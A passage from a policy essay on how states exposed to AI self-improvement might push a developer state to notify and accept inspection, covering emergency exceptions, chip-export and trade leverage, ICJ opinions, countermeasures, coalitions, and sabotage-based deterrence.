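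A government might also need to move faster, for example to use a new model against a cyberattack already under way. The watercourses convention lets a state skip the waiting period when works are urgently needed to protect public health or safety. An AI treaty could allow the same for a named defensive task, provided the state gives all members its reasons within two days and accepts an inspection afterwards. The fear that a competitor is catching up shouldn't count as an emergency, because every developer could claim it at any time.

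### What could make a state of origin agree?

The United States has refused much weaker demands, so exposed states would have to offer it something or penalise it for refusing. Some of them control parts of the chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan produces most AI chips, and South Korean companies make most of the specialised memory. These governments could ask for proof of notification before licensing exports. But ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives the United States leverage over ASML, and Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military support. Cutting off supplies also would not affect the chips that developers already own.

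Access to markets is a less drastic tool. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and shared benefits the most promising incentives for joining a treaty. One plan they review, by Robert Trager and others, would have an international body certify states that enforced its safety standards. To stay certified, those states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. The Montreal Protocol also controls members' trade with non-members.

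Exposed states could also ask the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, to request an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice on whether governments must notify others about AI self-improvement. In December 1994 the Assembly voted 78 to 43, with 38 abstentions, to ask the Court about the legality of nuclear weapons, although the United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against. The Court answered 19 months later. An opinion wouldn't bind the United States, but a finding that it had a duty to notify would help states that wanted to take countermeasures.

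A countermeasure is an act that would normally break an international obligation but is lawful as a response to another state's breach. If the United States broke a duty to notify, Germany might suspend a research agreement with it. Germany would first have to ask the United States to comply and offer to negotiate. Its response would have to be proportionate and couldn't involve force. If no duty to notify existed, Germany would itself have broken international law by suspending the agreement. Until the law is clearer, exposed states would be safer with unfriendly acts that break no obligation, such as refusing to buy a developer's products for public services.

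Each of these tools works better when a coalition uses it. The middle powers that signed the Call for Control could set up a joint team of inspectors and make its approval a condition of selling AI to any of their governments. They wouldn't need American permission to begin. Canada led a similar effort to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997, without the United States, Russia or China. More than 160 countries joined, and the United States largely stopped using such mines. But Finland, which helped launch the Call, left the mine ban in January 2026 because it feared Russia. A coalition on AI could break up in the same way if its members came to think they needed the dangerous technology themselves.

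Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe a much rougher kind of leverage. They expect that if one state tried to gain a decisive lead through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert means and cyberattacks and striking data centres if those failed. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and argue that the threat would deter every major power from trying.

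Critics doubt that it would work so neatly. Arnold (2025) argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that rivals can't reliably tell how close a project is to a breakthrough, so they could strike too late or attack something harmless. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of RAND, an American research organisation, question whether such threats would keep the competition stable. AI self-improvement makes the problem Arnold describes worse because it is so easy to hide.

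Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would regulate sabotage. Members could disable a forbidden project as a last resort, by military action if necessary, provided that they publicly explained their purpose and stopped once the danger had passed. Other members would promise not to retaliate. Members could also act against projects in states that had never joined, and those states may not accept that training a model justifies an attack on them. The UN Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and it is hard to describe a training run as an armed attack.

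Barbados can't sabotage anyone's data centre, so threats of sabotage would give a say only to a few powerful states. But they give the United States a reason to accept inspectors. China would be less likely to attack an American project if inspectors it had helped to choose confirmed that the project was within agreed limits, and the inspectors could also send their report to Barbados.
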